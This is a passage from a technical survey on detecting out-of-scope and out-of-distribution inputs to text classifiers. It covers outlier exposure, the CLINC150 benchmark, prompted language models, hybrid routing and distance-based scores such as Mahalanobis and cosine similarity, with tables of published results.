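ToxiGen is also a doubtful example of an unknown class, since its texts are toxic or harmless, like the known ones. Abbas and colleagues examined 145 ToxiGen texts that their classifier had failed to reject and found that it had labeled the toxicity of 111 correctly. As with the IMDB reviews, accepting these texts was often the right decision.

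### Is diversity enough?

The basic objection to outlier exposure is that any collection of outliers leaves out most of what people might write. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the outliers need not resemble the unknown inputs, provided they are realistic and diverse. For example, training on photographs of natural scenes helped a classifier of house numbers reject emojis.

Their evidence on diversity also comes from images. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. Its average AUPR was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. When the datasets were swapped, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were too few to improve a CIFAR-100 classifier noticeably. The number of outlier images mattered less, since 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million worked almost as well as larger samples.

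Other work on images supports the reply even more strongly. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to separate a single ImageNet class from random photographs of other things. With only 64 such photographs, the classifiers beat the best earlier methods at detecting classes absent from training. But accuracy dropped quickly when Ruff and colleagues blurred the 64 photographs even slightly. They conclude that each photograph is so informative because it has features at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. A short banking request has no obvious equivalent to these features, so the result may not carry over to text.

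The evidence on text is less favourable. Using half a million varied sentences as outliers did little to help Zhan and colleagues' classifier reject unknown requests, and using Wikipedia text improved BERT only slightly on withheld classes. Diverse outliers seem to be enough for unknowns far from the known classes, which a broad collection of text can roughly represent. Rejecting unknowns close to those classes requires outliers that are also close to them, and these are the hardest to produce without mislabelling some known texts as outliers.

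Training on outliers that are close to the known classes can weaken detection of other kinds of unknown input. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers, their classifier became better at detecting the hardest unknown images but slightly worse at detecting plain noise.

How to choose outliers was still an open problem in 2026. *AP-OOD* tested auxiliary web text on a summarisation model, and detection kept improving as the number of auxiliary texts grew towards 10,000. But the paper lists the choice of this text as a main limitation, because that choice determines where the boundary between known and unknown falls. It also notes that a large, varied collection is not always available, for instance when a translation system works from a less widely spoken language.

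## Out-of-scope requests and the CLINC150 benchmark

The tests described so far take their unknown texts from other datasets or from withheld classes. For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) asked people to write them instead. Their dataset, now known as CLINC150, has 22,500 requests to a digital assistant in 150 known classes and 1,200 requests that belong to none of them. Researchers who study assistants call the classes intents and the requests outside them out-of-scope.

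The intents cover ten domains, including banking, travel, cooking and small talk. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. The out-of-scope set has 100 requests for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

### Writing requests that fit no class

Crowd workers wrote the requests by rephrasing an example or by responding to a described situation. Some of the out-of-scope requests were mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but matching none of them. Others came from prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four requests per prompt. Only about 69% of the requests written for these prompts were out of scope, so the labelling required expert knowledge of all 150 intents.

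The out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 are harder to reject than text from a foreign dataset because they were collected in the same way as the in-scope requests and have the same style. Larson and colleagues also put all the requests in lower case and removed the final punctuation. For example, "create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope, while "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" belongs to the intent for sending texts.

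For a narrower assistant, most of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are far unknowns. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues checked 100 of them and found four related to banking and none related to credit cards, so they built their near unknowns from withheld banking intents.

They also tested whether shared keywords explain why RoBERTa confuses such intents. For the most confused pairs, they masked the five words that the two intents shared most often, but RoBERTa still confused most of the pairs. For example, masking reduced one request to "i … to … what day i … to … my water …", and RoBERTa still assigned it to the known intent "bill balance" with a probability of 0.84. So a word like "transfer" is probably only part of the reason a classifier accepts "Transfer me to a human".

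### Three ways to reject

Larson and colleagues compared three ways of rejecting out-of-scope requests:

- **Extra class:** train a 151st class on out-of-scope examples.
- **Threshold:** reject a request if the classifier's probability for its answer is too low.
- **Separate detector:** first decide whether a request is in scope, then pass it to a classifier for the 150 intents.

The training data for the separate detector contained 15,000 known requests but only 250 out-of-scope ones. To reduce the imbalance, Larson and colleagues either cut the known requests to 1,000 or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the out-of-scope examples.

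The table gives results for three of the seven classifiers tested: BERT, a small network on ready-made sentence vectors, and a support vector machine (SVM) on word counts. Accuracy is measured on known requests, and recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system rejects.

| Way of rejecting | BERT: accuracy | BERT: recall | Small network: accuracy | Small network: recall | SVM: accuracy | SVM: recall |
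|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% | 93.5% | 47.4% | 91.0% | 14.5% |
| Extra class, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% | 94.1% | 53.9% | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% | 93.4% | 49.1% | 88.2% | 18.0% |
| Separate detector, fewer known requests | 94.4% | 46.5% | 90.1% | 52.8% | 88.4% | 32.2% |
| Separate detector, Wikipedia added | 96.0% | 40.4% | 92.9% | 32.4% | 89.3% | 37.7% |

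BERT classified about 96% of in-scope requests correctly but missed at least two fifths of the out-of-scope ones. The highest out-of-scope recall in the experiment was 66.0%, from the Rasa platform trained with 250 out-of-scope examples. Increasing the number of these examples from 100 to 250 helped every classifier, but they are expensive to collect.

The gap between accuracy and recall is partly due to how Larson and colleagues set the threshold. They chose the value with the best validation score across all intents, counting "out-of-scope" as one more intent, so rejection had little weight. Yet they consider false acceptances worse than false rejections, because a false acceptance gives the user a completely wrong response, while a false rejection only asks the user to try again. Allowing a lower accuracy can raise recall considerably. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues chose thresholds that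 maximised the sum of accuracy and recall. With ten banking intents and ten training examples for each, BERT then rejected 96.8% of the out-of-scope requests at an accuracy of 77.5%.

### Asking a language model

A general language model can do the same job without training on the intents. The operator writes a prompt that describes the task and lists the intents, and the model answers with the name of one intent or "unknown". For the banking assistant, the prompt would list "balance", "transfer" and "lost card", followed by the customer's message. To add a service, the operator adds a name to the list. The model outputs a decision rather than an anomaly score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

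ChatGPT did poorly in early tests of rejecting unknown requests. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested it, then a GPT-3.5 model, on CLINC150 with some intents withheld. It rejected 58% of unknown requests when 25% of the intents were known, but only 33% when 75% were known. UniNL, a fine-tuned classifier that compares each request with its nearest training examples, rejected 77% and 84% in the same two settings. When the prompt listed all 150 intents, ChatGPT answered about 8.5% of test requests with an intent that was not on the list.

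A further test varied the number of known intents and kept 20 others as unknowns. The table gives the share of unknown requests rejected.

| Known intents | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, five examples per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| 20 | 48.5% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| 30 | 30.6% | 47.6% | 78.1% |
| 40 | 31.9% | 32.8% | 77.3% |

With 40 intents, the examples raised ChatGPT's accuracy on known requests from 67% to 87% but hardly changed its rejection of unknown ones.

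Newer models handle long lists much better. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests with a prompt that listed all 150 intents without examples. RoBERTa, with an extra class trained on 250 out-of-scope examples, caught 58.1%, about as well as BERT did in 2019. Claude was less accurate than RoBERTa on known requests (89.2% versus 96.0%), although the paper calls their accuracy comparable. The published percentages imply roughly the following numbers of errors on the 5,500 test requests.

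| Error | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope request accepted | 419 | 144 |
| Known request rejected | 11 | 158 |
| Known request given the wrong intent | 169 | 328 |
| Total | 599 | 630 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the models made different errors. RoBERTa almost never rejected a known request, which suggests that it predicted the extra class far too rarely. A threshold that gave RoBERTa 158 false rejections might have caught many more out-of-scope requests, but the paper did not test one. The experiment therefore shows that a prompted model can beat a simple trained detector at rejection, but not that it can beat a well-tuned one. The 85.6% is also not an upper limit for language models, since Haiku is a small model and stronger ones were already available.

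Claude has a clearer advantage when the intents change. A RoBERTa model trained on 75 of the intents scored 0% on the other 75, because it had no outputs for them, while Claude scored about 94% on both halves. But Claude took a median of 981 milliseconds per request, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa, and cost $0.25 per thousand requests.

The accuracy of smaller language models still varies widely between datasets. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters. It measured only whether a model named the right intent, not whether it could reject out-of-scope requests. Average accuracy was 80.7% on a dataset with 7 intents and 46.8% on CLINC150. The number of intents doesn't fully explain the difference, because the average was only 37.8% for a mattress retailer's chatbot with 20 intents.

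The breadth of the intents also affects out-of-scope detection. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) built test sets by merging narrow intents into broader ones and varying how many intents the prompt listed. Both changes hurt out-of-scope detection more in the language models than in a small trained classifier. A bank would therefore probably do better to list "freeze card" and "replace card" separately than to combine them as "card services".

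### Passing uncertain requests to a language model

A hybrid system uses a small classifier for easy requests and a language model for the rest. Arora and colleagues built one in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small sentence encoder and classifier on the known intents. Add copies of the training texts with keywords removed or replaced by random strings, and label these copies out-of-scope.
2. Run each new request through the classifier several times with dropout switched on, and measure how much the predictions vary.
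3. Keep the classifier's answer if the variance is low. Otherwise, send the request to a language model, with descriptions of the intents and similar training examples in the prompt.

Suppose the system sends a request to the language model when the variance across five classifier runs is above 0.01. If the runs give a balance request probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94 for "balance", the variance is 0.0002, so the system keeps the classifier's answer. If they give "Transfer me to a human" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 for "transfer", the variance is 0.052, so the request goes to the language model, which can answer that the request fits no intent.

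The table gives averages over six sets of real chatbot requests, three of them from Amazon. F1 here covers known and out-of-scope requests together.

| System | F1 | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 0.658 | 0.03 s |
| Hybrid, 5 runs | 0.680 | 0.75 s |
| Hybrid, 10 runs | 0.696 | 1.01 s |
| Hybrid, 20 runs | 0.697 | 1.29 s |
| Claude 3 Haiku for every request | 0.736 | 2.35 s |

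With ten runs, the hybrid gained about half of the language model's advantage in 43% of the time. More runs brought almost no further gain. Arora and colleagues say the hybrid comes within about 2% of the language model, but that figure excludes a dataset whose training requests came from a different service.

The hybrid can't correct an error the classifier makes confidently. If all five runs give "freeze account" a probability near 0.95 for "account blocked", the language model never receives the request. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, measured how often this happens with a different uncertainty score. In their system, between 4% and 30% of out-of-scope requests to a fitness retailer's chatbot never reached the language model, depending on the cut-off.

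Their design also shortens the list of intents. The classifier picks the three likeliest, and a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1-8B chooses one of them or "out-of-scope". Fine-tuning needs no real out-of-scope requests, because a known request paired with three wrong intents can serve as an example. On three public chatbot datasets, fine-tuning raised average F1 from 0.628 to 0.761 at the setting that passed the most requests to the language model. Sending it every request took more computation but did no better, with an F1 of 0.757. The language model also cannot choose the right intent if the classifier has left it off the short list.

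Shortening the list does not always help much. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) kept only the most likely intents, up to a combined probability of 85%. With a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this raised F1 on out-of-scope remarks to a hospital robot from 33.3 to 45.0. On dialogue from television shows, F1 rose only from 28.5 to 29.5. BERT alone reached 49.4 on that dialogue, but it identified only about 11% of the in-scope remarks correctly.

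### Specialised detectors in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have continued to improve small detectors that need no language model at inference. *DROID* combines two sentence encoders, one general and one adapted to assistant requests. The adapted encoder learns from unlabelled text to give similar vectors to a sentence and a damaged copy of it. Both encoders then stay fixed while a classifier with about 1.6 million parameters learns the known intents and an "unknown" class, using artificial outliers as examples of the latter. DROID also rejects a request if no known intent has a probability of at least 0.7.

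The method that Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) propose in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method…* trains no encoder at all. It takes sentence vectors from MiniLM, a model with 22 million parameters, and splits the training requests of each intent into two clusters. People can ask for a balance in quite different ways, so two small regions may fit an intent better than one large one. Each cluster gets a radius of

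$$r = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's training requests to its centre. The distance gives less weight to dimensions in which the cluster varies widely. The method rejects a request that lies outside every cluster and passes the others to a separate classifier.

If *μ* is 2.0 and *σ* is 0.4, setting *λ* to 0.5 gives a radius of 2.2, and setting it to 1 gives 2.4. A request at a distance of 2.3 is outside the first boundary but inside the second. Xu and colleagues set *λ* to 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for the other datasets. They used some out-of-scope examples to choose these values.

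The table compares both detectors with ADB, which draws a single ball around each class. Each cell gives F1 on known classes, then on unknown requests.

| Dataset | Known classes | ADB | DROID | Multi-cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 77.9 / 92.4 | 94.0 / 98.6 | 71.8 / 95.0 |
| CLINC150 | 50% | 85.1 / 88.6 | 93.8 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 92.0 |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 89.0 / 84.9 | 93.2 / 92.5 | 66.3 / 87.1 |
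| Banking77 | 25% | 70.9 / 85.1 | 85.0 / 96.6 | 75.8 / 94.0 |
| Banking77 | 50% | 81.4 / 79.4 | 87.9 / 94.4 | 74.9 / 88.2 |
| Banking77 | 75% | 86.4 / 67.3 | 89.1 / 91.2 | 70.3 / 86.5 |

On CLINC150, the multi-cluster method rejects out-of-scope requests slightly better than ADB but does much worse on known classes. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the separate classifier and suggest replacing it. The narrow boundary may also contribute. If the distances followed a bell curve, about 31% of a cluster's own training requests would lie beyond *μ* + 0.5*σ*, although some of them would fall inside another cluster.

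DROID's much larger lead may not be comparable because the test sets differ. DROID adds CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope requests to the test set of every dataset, including Banking77. Both papers report identical ADB scores, which match the 2022 results in the previous comparison of DOC and ADB, so both probably copied them from tests without these requests.

The extra requests can change the score considerably. With 75% of Banking77's classes known, the ordinary test set has 2,320 known requests and 760 unknown ones. A detector that catches 80% of the unknown requests and wrongly rejects 10% of the known ones has an F1 of 76 on unknown requests. If it also catches 97% of the 1,200 added requests, which have little to do with banking, its F1 rises to 89 even though it does no better on banking requests.

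There are other reasons for caution about DROID's figures. The paper describes the threshold as calibrated on known requests only, but the validation set also contains 221 unrelated texts labelled as unknown. The results table also gives the same MSP scores for StackOverflow as for CLINC150, which must be a copying error. Adapting the encoder does seem to matter a great deal. On Banking77 with 25% of the classes known, the adapted encoder gave an F1 of 90.8 on known classes, compared with 65.6 for an unadapted version. But the main results list 85.0, not 90.8, for what appears to be the same configuration.

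### Wrong labels and scores near the ceiling

Some labels in these datasets are wrong. In Banking77, "How do I check security settings using the app?" has the label for a card that does not work. A classifier that has learned this mistake scores higher on the question than one that gives it a more sensible label.

Out-of-scope labels are especially easy to get wrong because the annotator has to rule out every known intent. Of every 100 requests that workers wrote for CLINC150's out-of-scope prompts, about 31 were in scope. If reviewers had missed 5% of those 31, about 2% of the requests left in the out-of-scope set would be mislabeled, and a perfect system's correct answers on them would be counted as errors.

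Overlapping intents cause a similar problem. Ganesh and colleagues found that confusing "play music" with "music query" was the most common error for 21 of their 41 models on MASSIVE, a set of requests to voice assistants. They suspect the labels are more to blame than the models. If a test withheld only one of these intents, a detector could lose points for accepting a request that reasonably fits the other. People also struggle with ambiguous labels. Castillo-López and colleagues cite a human F1 of only 62.8 for out-of-scope remarks in the television dialogue.

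Label errors matter most when scores are high. DROID's F1 of 98.6 on unknown requests in CLINC150 corresponds to about 130 errors among 5,700 test requests, or 2.3%. If 2% of the labels were wrong, a system with an F1 of 99 might have learned the dataset's mistakes rather than become better at rejecting unknown requests, and someone would have to read the disputed requests to find out.

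## Mahalanobis distance in the last layer of a transformer

The multi-cluster detector of Xu and colleagues measures how far a request lies from known requests, giving less weight to dimensions in which the known requests vary widely. Mahalanobis distance, a measure from classical statistics, is the standard way to do this. Lee and colleagues used it to detect unknown images in 2018. For text, researchers usually compute it from the last layer's representation, before the classification head turns that representation into logits.

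A distance between representations uses information that MSP, energy and OpenMax lose when the classification head reduces 768 numbers to a few logits, but it can't recover what the network discarded before the head.

### Distance to the nearest class centre

The method runs the *n* training texts through the network and averages the representations of each class to get its centre *μ<sub>c</sub>*. It then computes a single covariance matrix for all the classes:

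$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\sum_{x \in c}\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}$$

The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each dimension around the class centres. The other entries describe how pairs of dimensions vary together. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

$$d(x) = \min_c\;\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

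Suppose each representation has only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.01, and the nearest class centre is at (0, 0). A message at (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/4, or 2.25, and a message at (0, 0.5) has one of 0.25/0.01, or 25. With a threshold of 10, the classifier accepts the first message and rejects the second, although the first is six times as far from the centre in Euclidean distance. Known texts often differ from the centre by 3 in the first dimension, where that is 1.5 standard deviations, but rarely by 0.5 in the second, where that is five.

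Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between dimensions. If both dimensions have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, known texts that are high in one tend to be high in the other. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from a centre at (0, 0) in ordinary distance, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.05 for the first and 20 for the second.

A separate covariance matrix for each class would describe the classes more accurately, but there is rarely enough data to estimate one. A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless it is estimated from more than 768 texts. CLINC150 has 15,000 training requests but only 100 per class. The drawback of sharing one matrix is that every class gets a boundary of the same shape and size, even if some classes are much more varied than others.

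### Cosine similarity to the nearest training text

A simpler score needs no centres and no matrix. It compares the new text with each stored training text and keeps the highest cosine similarity:

$$d_{\cos}(x) = 1 - \max_j \frac{h(x)\cdot h(x_j)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x_j)\rVert}$$

If the stored texts are at (8, 6) and (0, 5), a message at (4, 3) has similarities of 1 and 0.6 to them, so its anomaly score is 0. Only a vector's direction counts, so it doesn't matter that (8, 6) is twice as long as (4, 3).

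Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, use a similar score. They scale all vectors to length 1 and measure the Euclidean distance to the *k*-th nearest training text. The squared distance between such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so with *k* = 1 the two scores rank inputs identically.

Comparing individual texts requires no assumption about the shape of a class, so it also works when a class forms several clusters. However, it takes 15,000 comparisons for CLINC150, instead of 150 with class centres. *ReMaD* (2026), which adapts classifiers and detectors to new domains, rules the method out for its purposes partly because it can require a lot of computation on large datasets.

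### The encoder and the score

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) ran the main test of Mahalanobis distance on assistant requests in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. They used the CLINC150 dataset with its out-of-scope requests, as well as ROSTD and SNIPS. ROSTD has about 30,000 training requests in 12 classes, and its unknown requests are mostly subjective, vague or emotional. SNIPS has seven intents and no unknown requests, so they withheld intents at random and kept about 75% of the data as known.

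They tested a bag of words, convolutional and LSTM networks on pretrained word vectors, and several sizes of BERT and RoBERTa. They trained each encoder on known classes only and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives results on CLINC150. "Unknown accepted" is the share of unknown requests the system accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones, and "known rejected" is the share of known requests it rejects when it rejects 95% of unknown ones.

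| Encoder and score | AUROC | Unknown accepted | Known rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, MSP | 91.5% | 43.9% | 31.7% |
| Convolutional network, MSP | 94.1% | 24.4% | 26.4% |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 27.8% | 16.4% |
| BERT Base, Mahalanobis | 97.3% | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1% | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 7.3% | 6.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the encoder. Replacing the bag of words with RoBERTa raised the AUROC of MSP by 5.6 points, and then replacing MSP with Mahalanobis distance added another 1.3. Replacing the convolutional network with RoBERTa added 3.0 points with MSP and 3.2 with Mahalanobis distance, while keeping the convolutional network and changing only its score added 1.1. But a small gain can still be useful when AUROC is already near its maximum. With RoBERTa, switching from MSP to Mahalanobis distance cut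 the share of unknown requests accepted from 12.5% to 7.3%.

These figures add a RoBERTa classifier with a well-chosen threshold, which the previous section's comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 lacked. Claude caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejected 3.5% of known ones. At a false-rejection rate of 5%, RoBERTa caught 87.5% with MSP and 92.7% with Mahalanobis distance. The false-rejection rates differ slightly, but a small trained classifier is competitive with Claude when its threshold is well chosen.

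On ROSTD, AUROC was 94.2% for the bag of words and 99.3% for RoBERTa with MSP, which left little room for improvement with Mahalanobis distance (99.8%). Results on SNIPS varied more. RoBERTa's AUROC was 95.3 ± 2.8% with MSP and 97.6 ± 1.9% with Mahalanobis distance, and the share of unknown requests accepted fell from 18.2 ± 9.1% to 11.2 ± 10.5%. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the large variance to the choice of withheld intents. For example, detection was hard when searching for film screenings was a known intent and searching for creative works was withheld. Averages over different splits don't show whether Mahalanobis distance consistently beat MSP on the same split.

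How well Mahalanobis distance works depends on the representation it uses. With the convolutional network on SNIPS, it did worse than MSP, with an AUROC of 87.1 ± 9.4% compared with 93.7 ± 2.3%.

### What still gets through

Some of the worst errors on CLINC150 were labeling mistakes. "Give me the weather forecast for today" is labeled out of scope, although the dataset has a weather intent. Other errors involved requests that really were out of scope but resembled known intents. The detector accepted "read my friend's text message" because it resembles requests to send a text message, and it confused a question about an actress's age with the intent for asking the assistant's age. On ROSTD, some errors arose because known requests were worded differently in the test set than in the training set.

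Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the successes to the geometry of the representations. After training on CLINC150, RoBERTa's class centres were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0, compared with 0.35 for the convolutional network. Known requests stayed close to their own centres, and since 150 centres span at most 150 dimensions, these requests varied little in the remaining dimensions. Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in those remaining dimensions, where out-of-scope requests stood out.

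Unlike Mahalanobis distance, Euclidean distance doesn't magnify differences along directions in which the training data varies little, and it did far worse on CLINC150. *Trust The Typical* shows a similar gap on embeddings of safe and toxic texts, where Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 94.4% and Euclidean distance 73.3%.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

RoBERTa showed this pattern only after fine-tuning, which here means training the pretrained network further on the known classes. Podolskiy and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is crucial. Uppaal and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their tests, a pretrained RoBERTa with no fine-tuning detected unknown texts almost perfectly, and fine-tuning made detection worse. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested semantic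 and background shift separately and found that fine-tuning improves detection of semantic shift but harms detection of background shift.

The table gives the share of unknown texts that RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. NewsCategory and AGNews contain news, and RTE contains sentence pairs.

| Test by | Known texts | Unknown texts | Shift | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
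|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | 20 Newsgroups | RTE | Both | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| Uppaal and colleagues | 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 | Both | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Uppaal and colleagues | IMDB | SST-2 | Background | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| Uppaal and colleagues | NewsCategory | Withheld classes | Semantic | 93.9% | 46.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | SST-2 | IMDB | Background | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | AGNews | Withheld classes | Semantic | 87.6% | 64.1% |
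| Chen and colleagues | ROSTD | Unknown requests | Semantic | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | CLINC150 | Unknown requests | Semantic | 73.3% | 12.3% |

The results agree once the tests are grouped by the type of shift between known and unknown texts. Podolskiy and colleagues tested on unknown requests in the same style as the known ones, and fine-tuning also helps with this type of shift in the other two papers. Uppaal and colleagues got their near-perfect results on texts from other datasets. On withheld news classes, the pretrained model's AUROC was 55.0%, barely better than guessing, and fine-tuning raised it to 87.7%.

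Uppaal and colleagues found that in the pretrained model, the centres of the 20 newsgroups were only 1.5 degrees apart on average, so the whole dataset formed one tight cluster. Texts from another dataset formed a separate cluster, which is easy to detect by distance, but a new class from the same source falls inside the known cluster. Fine-tuning moved the class centres to about 91 degrees apart. This makes room between the classes for new ones, but texts from other datasets can also end up there, closer to the known classes than before.

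Chen and colleagues trace the harm to lost information about general features of language. While fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, they repeatedly tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the model's representations how long a sentence was and whether someone had swapped two adjacent words. As accuracy on SST-2's film reviews rose, the classifier got worse at both tasks, and detection of IMDB reviews also declined. Length alone almost separates these datasets, since SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews 230.

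The decline in both abilities is only correlational evidence for the explanation, but a further experiment supports it. Chen and colleagues trained the classification head first, with the rest of the network fixed, and then fine-tuned everything, which preserves more of the pretrained features. The average share of texts accepted fell from 81.0% to 60.3% under background shift but rose from 33.9% to 41.6% under semantic shift.

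Much of this harm is irrelevant to open-set recognition, because a classifier trained on SST-2 should normally accept IMDB reviews. Chen and colleagues reply that accuracy tends to drop significantly under background shift, so rejecting such inputs is the cautious choice where mistakes have serious consequences. The more serious problem for an open-set classifier is accepting far unknowns, such as requests meant for an assistant that reach a newsgroup classifier. The fine-tuned model accepted 18.9% of these requests, while the pretrained model accepted none.

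The pretrained model can't be used alone because it can't classify. Its accuracy on 20 Newsgroups was 5.3%, the same as guessing. Uppaal and colleagues tried training only a classification head on top of it, but their best version reached only 61% after 100 passes through the data, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. They recommend stopping fine-tuning early instead. With one of their training methods, AUROC on RTE was 95.5% after one pass and 91.9% after ten.

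### Combining both models

Chen and colleagues' method, GNOME, uses both the pretrained and the fine-tuned network and averages their distances. The two distances are on different scales, so GNOME first normalises each by subtracting the mean distance for known validation texts and dividing by the standard deviation. If a message has a pretrained distance of 900, and known texts average 800 with a standard deviation of 50, its normalised value is 2. If its fine-tuned distance is 500, and known texts average 600 with a standard deviation of 100, that value is −1, and the combined score is 0.5.

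GNOME accepted an average of 13.0% of far unknowns from other tasks, compared with 17.9% for the pretrained model and 32.3% for the fine-tuned one. On CLINC150 it accepted 14.9%, slightly more than the fine-tuned model. Its drawbacks are that it needs a second pass through a network and that, with a classifier trained on SST-2, it rejected almost every IMDB review.

The pretrained model's poor results on new classes also depend on which vector represents the text. Chen and colleagues normally used the last layer's vector for a special token at the start of the text. When they instead averaged all the token vectors in the first and last layers, the share of texts wrongly accepted under semantic shift fell from 70.7% to 47.5%. This suggests that earlier layers also hold useful information, which the methods in the next section assume.

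But averaging can hide what is unusual about a text. In a small example from *AP-OOD*, known texts have one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unknown texts have one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. AP-OOD instead learns which tokens to weight. For a model trained to summarise BBC news, it detected articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with an AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 69.0% for Mahalanobis distance on averaged vectors. This shows that averages lose information, but it doesn't show that a classifier should reject such articles, because a different publisher is mainly a background shift.

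### Distances in larger language models

BERT and RoBERTa read a whole text at once. Most large language models are decoders, which read a text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the entire text. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, used that vector from LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. To create near unknowns, they withheld half of the banking or travel intents in CLINC150.

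Without fine-tuning, all the models detected texts from other datasets almost perfectly. Larger models did better on near unknowns. With cosine similarity, AUROC rose from 89.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 95.6% for the 65-billion-parameter model on banking, and from 88.7% to 97.6% on travel. Fine-tuning the smaller model to write the name of the correct intent helped about as much as the extra parameters, raising its AUROC to 96.4% on banking and 97.8% on travel.

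The encoder again mattered more than the score. Both models were fine-tuned. On the banking test, RoBERTa Large had an AUROC of 67.0% with MSP and 82.1% with Mahalanobis distance. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had 93.6% and 95.8%. RoBERTa accepted most questions about bills, such as "what are my bills this month", as requests for a bank balance. LLaMA usually rejected them but accepted "what is the balance on my bills".

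Liu and colleagues recommend cosine similarity over Mahalanobis distance. The two perform about equally with all the training data, but cosine similarity is clearly better when examples are scarce. With five examples per banking intent, AUROC was 96.2% for cosine similarity and 86.3% for Mahalanobis distance; with one example, it was 90.5% and 50%. A single example is its own class centre, so there is no spread from which to estimate a covariance matrix.

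Liu and colleagues' explanation for why cosine similarity works well is less convincing. They point out that RoBERTa's vectors lie in a narrow cone, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9991 between requests in CLINC150, compared with 0.47 for LLaMA. But detection depends on how inputs rank, and small differences in angle can still rank them correctly. In their test with 20 Newsgroups as known texts, pretrained RoBERTa and LLaMA both reached an AUROC of 99.8% with cosine similarity.

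### The likelihood ratio

A language model also provides a score that needs no class labels, the likelihood of the text. This is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. One might expect a model fine-tuned on known texts to give unknown texts a lower likelihood.

Likelihood is an unreliable way to detect unknown texts because it tends to fall as a text gets longer. Suppose a short unknown text has five tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and a known newsgroup post has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. Their likelihoods are 10<sup>−5</sup> and about 10<sup>−26</sup>, so the known post has a far lower likelihood even though the model predicts its individual tokens better.

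Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the fine-tuned model with the base model from which it came:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

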